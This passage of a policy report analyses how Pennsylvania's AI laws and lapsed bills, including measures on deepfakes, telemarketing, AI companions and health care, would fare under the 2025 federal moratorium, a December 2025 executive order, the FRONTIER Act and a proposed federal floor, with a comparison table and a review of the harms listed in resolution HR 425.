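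- **Developers:** Companies that build AI systems should assess the effects on privacy, due process and equal protection.
- **Work:** Employers should give reasonable notice of AI tools that could affect jobs, and report when AI displaces employees.
- **Schools:** Schools should adopt AI only where evidence shows that it helps students.
- **Data centers:** Municipalities should keep their zoning powers, and operators should report their electricity and water use each year.

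The advisers also wanted the state to review its AI laws every three to five years. These reviews would partly address the concern of Representative Gary Day, who opposed HR 425 because AI is changing quickly. A state can update its rules on a fixed schedule without waiting for Congress.

One of the advisers, Valerie Gaydos, is a Republican on the House Communications and Technology Committee. The Pennsylvania House Republicans' *Gaydos Responds to State AI Report, Highlights Role in Shaping Responsible Policy* (2026) promoted her part in the report on 7 April, three weeks before the committee's Republicans voted against HR 425. She could have supported many of the report's recommendations and still wanted Congress to set national rules without contradicting herself.

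The recommendation on developers is the most exposed to federal preemption. The 2025 moratorium would have stopped the state from enforcing a duty to assess AI systems for unequal treatment. The duty would also resemble the bias assessments in the Colorado law that the executive order criticised. The FRONTIER Act probably would not block the duty, because its limits on state disclosure and auditing rules concern catastrophic risk.

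### Six measures and four federal texts

The table below compares three Pennsylvania laws and three of the lapsed bills with the federal proposals. It treats the bills as if they had become law. "Probably" marks results where the wording leaves real doubt.

The columns are based on the moratorium that the U.S. House passed in May 2025, the exemptions in Section 8 of the December 2025 order, the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026, and Representative Lori Trahan's November summary of a floor-preemption revision. The answers in the last column are provisional because Trahan had published only a summary.

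A "No" for the executive order means only that no exemption covers the measure. White House advisers could ask Congress to preempt it, but Pennsylvania could enforce it in the meantime.

| Pennsylvania measure | Enforceable under the 2025 moratorium? | Exempt under the December order? | Enforceable under the FRONTIER Act? | Enforceable under the floor revision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act 125, sexual images | Yes: violations are crimes | Partly: child safety is exempt, but images of adults are not | Yes: it mainly punishes users, and the bill saves laws protecting minors | Yes: it is not a frontier-safety law |
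| Act 35, digital forgery | Yes: violations are crimes | No: fraud is not on the list | Yes: it exempts technology developers | Yes: it puts no duty on developers |
| Senate Bill 992, telemarketing | Probably: penalties are civil, but the ban covers any technology | No: consumer protection is not on the list | Yes: it regulates callers | Yes: callers are outside the frontier rules |
| House Bill 95, advertising | No: it singles out AI content and relies on civil liability | No: advertising is not on the list | Yes: it regulates advertisers | Yes: advertising is outside the frontier rules |
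| House Bill 2006, AI companions | No: it targets AI with civil fines, and the ban has no exception for children | Probably: its purpose is child safety, but age checks also affect adults | Probably: the bill saves laws protecting minors, but rules for adults have less protection | Probably: the revision should leave at least as much state law in force |
| House Bill 1925, health care | No: it targets AI in decisions about care | No: private health care is not on the list | Probably: care decisions fall outside the preempted areas, but amendments could matter | Probably: the same rules should survive |

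Under the moratorium, whether Pennsylvania could enforce an AI law would often have depended more on the type of penalty than on the harm the law addressed. The state could have imprisoned someone for a forged voice message, but could not have used a law written for chatbots to fine a company whose chatbot encouraged a child to commit suicide. House Bill 2006 would have avoided the ban if it carried criminal penalties, but prosecutors would then have had to prove each case beyond a reasonable doubt.

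Act 125 also covers images made with "artificial intelligence or photo editing software", so it treats AI like other tools that can do the same job. This second defense might have saved the act even under the U.S. House committee's version of the moratorium, which had no exception for crimes, though a defendant could have made the state argue the point in court.

To defend the telemarketing law, the state would have relied more heavily on the same kind of argument. The law bans deception using any technology and applies the same consent rule to ordinary recordings and AI voices. A telemarketer could have answered that the words "synthetic or computer-generated" single out AI, but the state would have had the better case because it could drop those words from a complaint and still accuse the caller of deception.

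Consumers could sue under House Bill 95 without any action by the state. The moratorium would probably have blocked those suits, even though it forbade a "State or political subdivision" to enforce AI laws and a consumer is neither. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the federal airline law, which also bars states from enforcing certain laws, blocked customers from suing under the Illinois consumer-fraud statute. The moratorium's text also included civil liability among the requirements that states could not place on AI.

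The companion bill would have done better under the other federal texts. The executive order's exemption for child safety probably covers age checks, even though adults would have to complete them too, because a company cannot protect children without knowing which users are children.

The FRONTIER Act could expose Pennsylvania to a legal challenge if legislators required companion companies to tell the attorney general whenever a safety filter failed in a conversation about suicide. The bill's savings clause would protect the rule for children, but for adults, a company that built its own model could argue that the rule was a preempted form of incident reporting. Under a federal floor, the state could probably keep the rule if a court or agency found that it protected people more than federal law did.

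Act 125's condition that a developer report abuse images to the national center should survive any similar argument. The condition is part of an exception to a criminal offence, it protects children, and it follows reporting procedures already in federal law.

The change from a ceiling to a floor would make little difference to these six measures, because none of them requires frontier developers to disclose catastrophic risks or hire outside auditors. The change matters much more to California, New York and Illinois, which have such laws, and to any Pennsylvania legislator who wants to copy them.

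The same pattern affects the broadband money, which depends on the Commerce Department's list of onerous laws. The two criminal acts and the telemarketing law do not require companies to change a model's truthful outputs, and they hardly count as forced disclosure. If House Bill 95 had become law, the department would have had an AI disclosure rule to consider. A duty to show that medical AI is free of bias would have been an even more obvious target. The state Senate kept Pennsylvania's risk of losing the money low by leaving the House bills unfinished, whatever its reasons.

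### The harms named in HR 425

HR 425 lists discrimination, job losses, cybercrime, environmental harm and opaque decisions, and cites the state's laws on deepfakes and sexual images.

The 2025 moratorium would have let Pennsylvania punish deepfakes, sexual images and cybercrime through criminal law. The state could also have limited data centers' use of water or electricity if it applied the same rules to AI as to other computing. It could have responded to job losses by paying for retraining or applying ordinary employment law, but it probably could not have required employers to give special notice before introducing AI.

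The moratorium would have let Pennsylvania address AI discrimination only in part. A job applicant in Erie could still have sued under the state's general civil rights law if biased software rejected her. But the state could not have required the employer to test the software or tell her that it had made the decision, so she might never have learned that she had a case. The moratorium would therefore have left Pennsylvania least able to address the harm from opaque decisions, and HR 425's sponsors could have emphasized this more than the criminal laws they cited.

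The December 2025 order left the state's power over all of these harms intact. Its exemptions would protect state laws on sexual images of children, most rules for data centers, and the state's own use of AI in areas such as public benefits. They do not cover discrimination or opaque decisions by private companies, job losses, or cybercrime against adults. Laws against AI discrimination are most at risk, because the order criticised Colorado's by name. General laws against fraud and hacking are much less likely targets, even without an exemption.

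Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, Pennsylvania could address nearly everything on HR 425's list by regulating the employers, landlords, insurers and criminals who use AI. The main exception is some cybercrime. The U.S. House text of the bill defines catastrophic risk to include a model helping someone build a cyberweapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but only when the incident exceeds casualty and damage thresholds like those in the June draft.

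Pennsylvania could therefore still prosecute a hacker who used AI to shut down a hospital in Scranton, but probably could not require the model's developer to publish its tests for attacks on that scale. The floor revision would let the state require this if its rule protected people more than the federal one.
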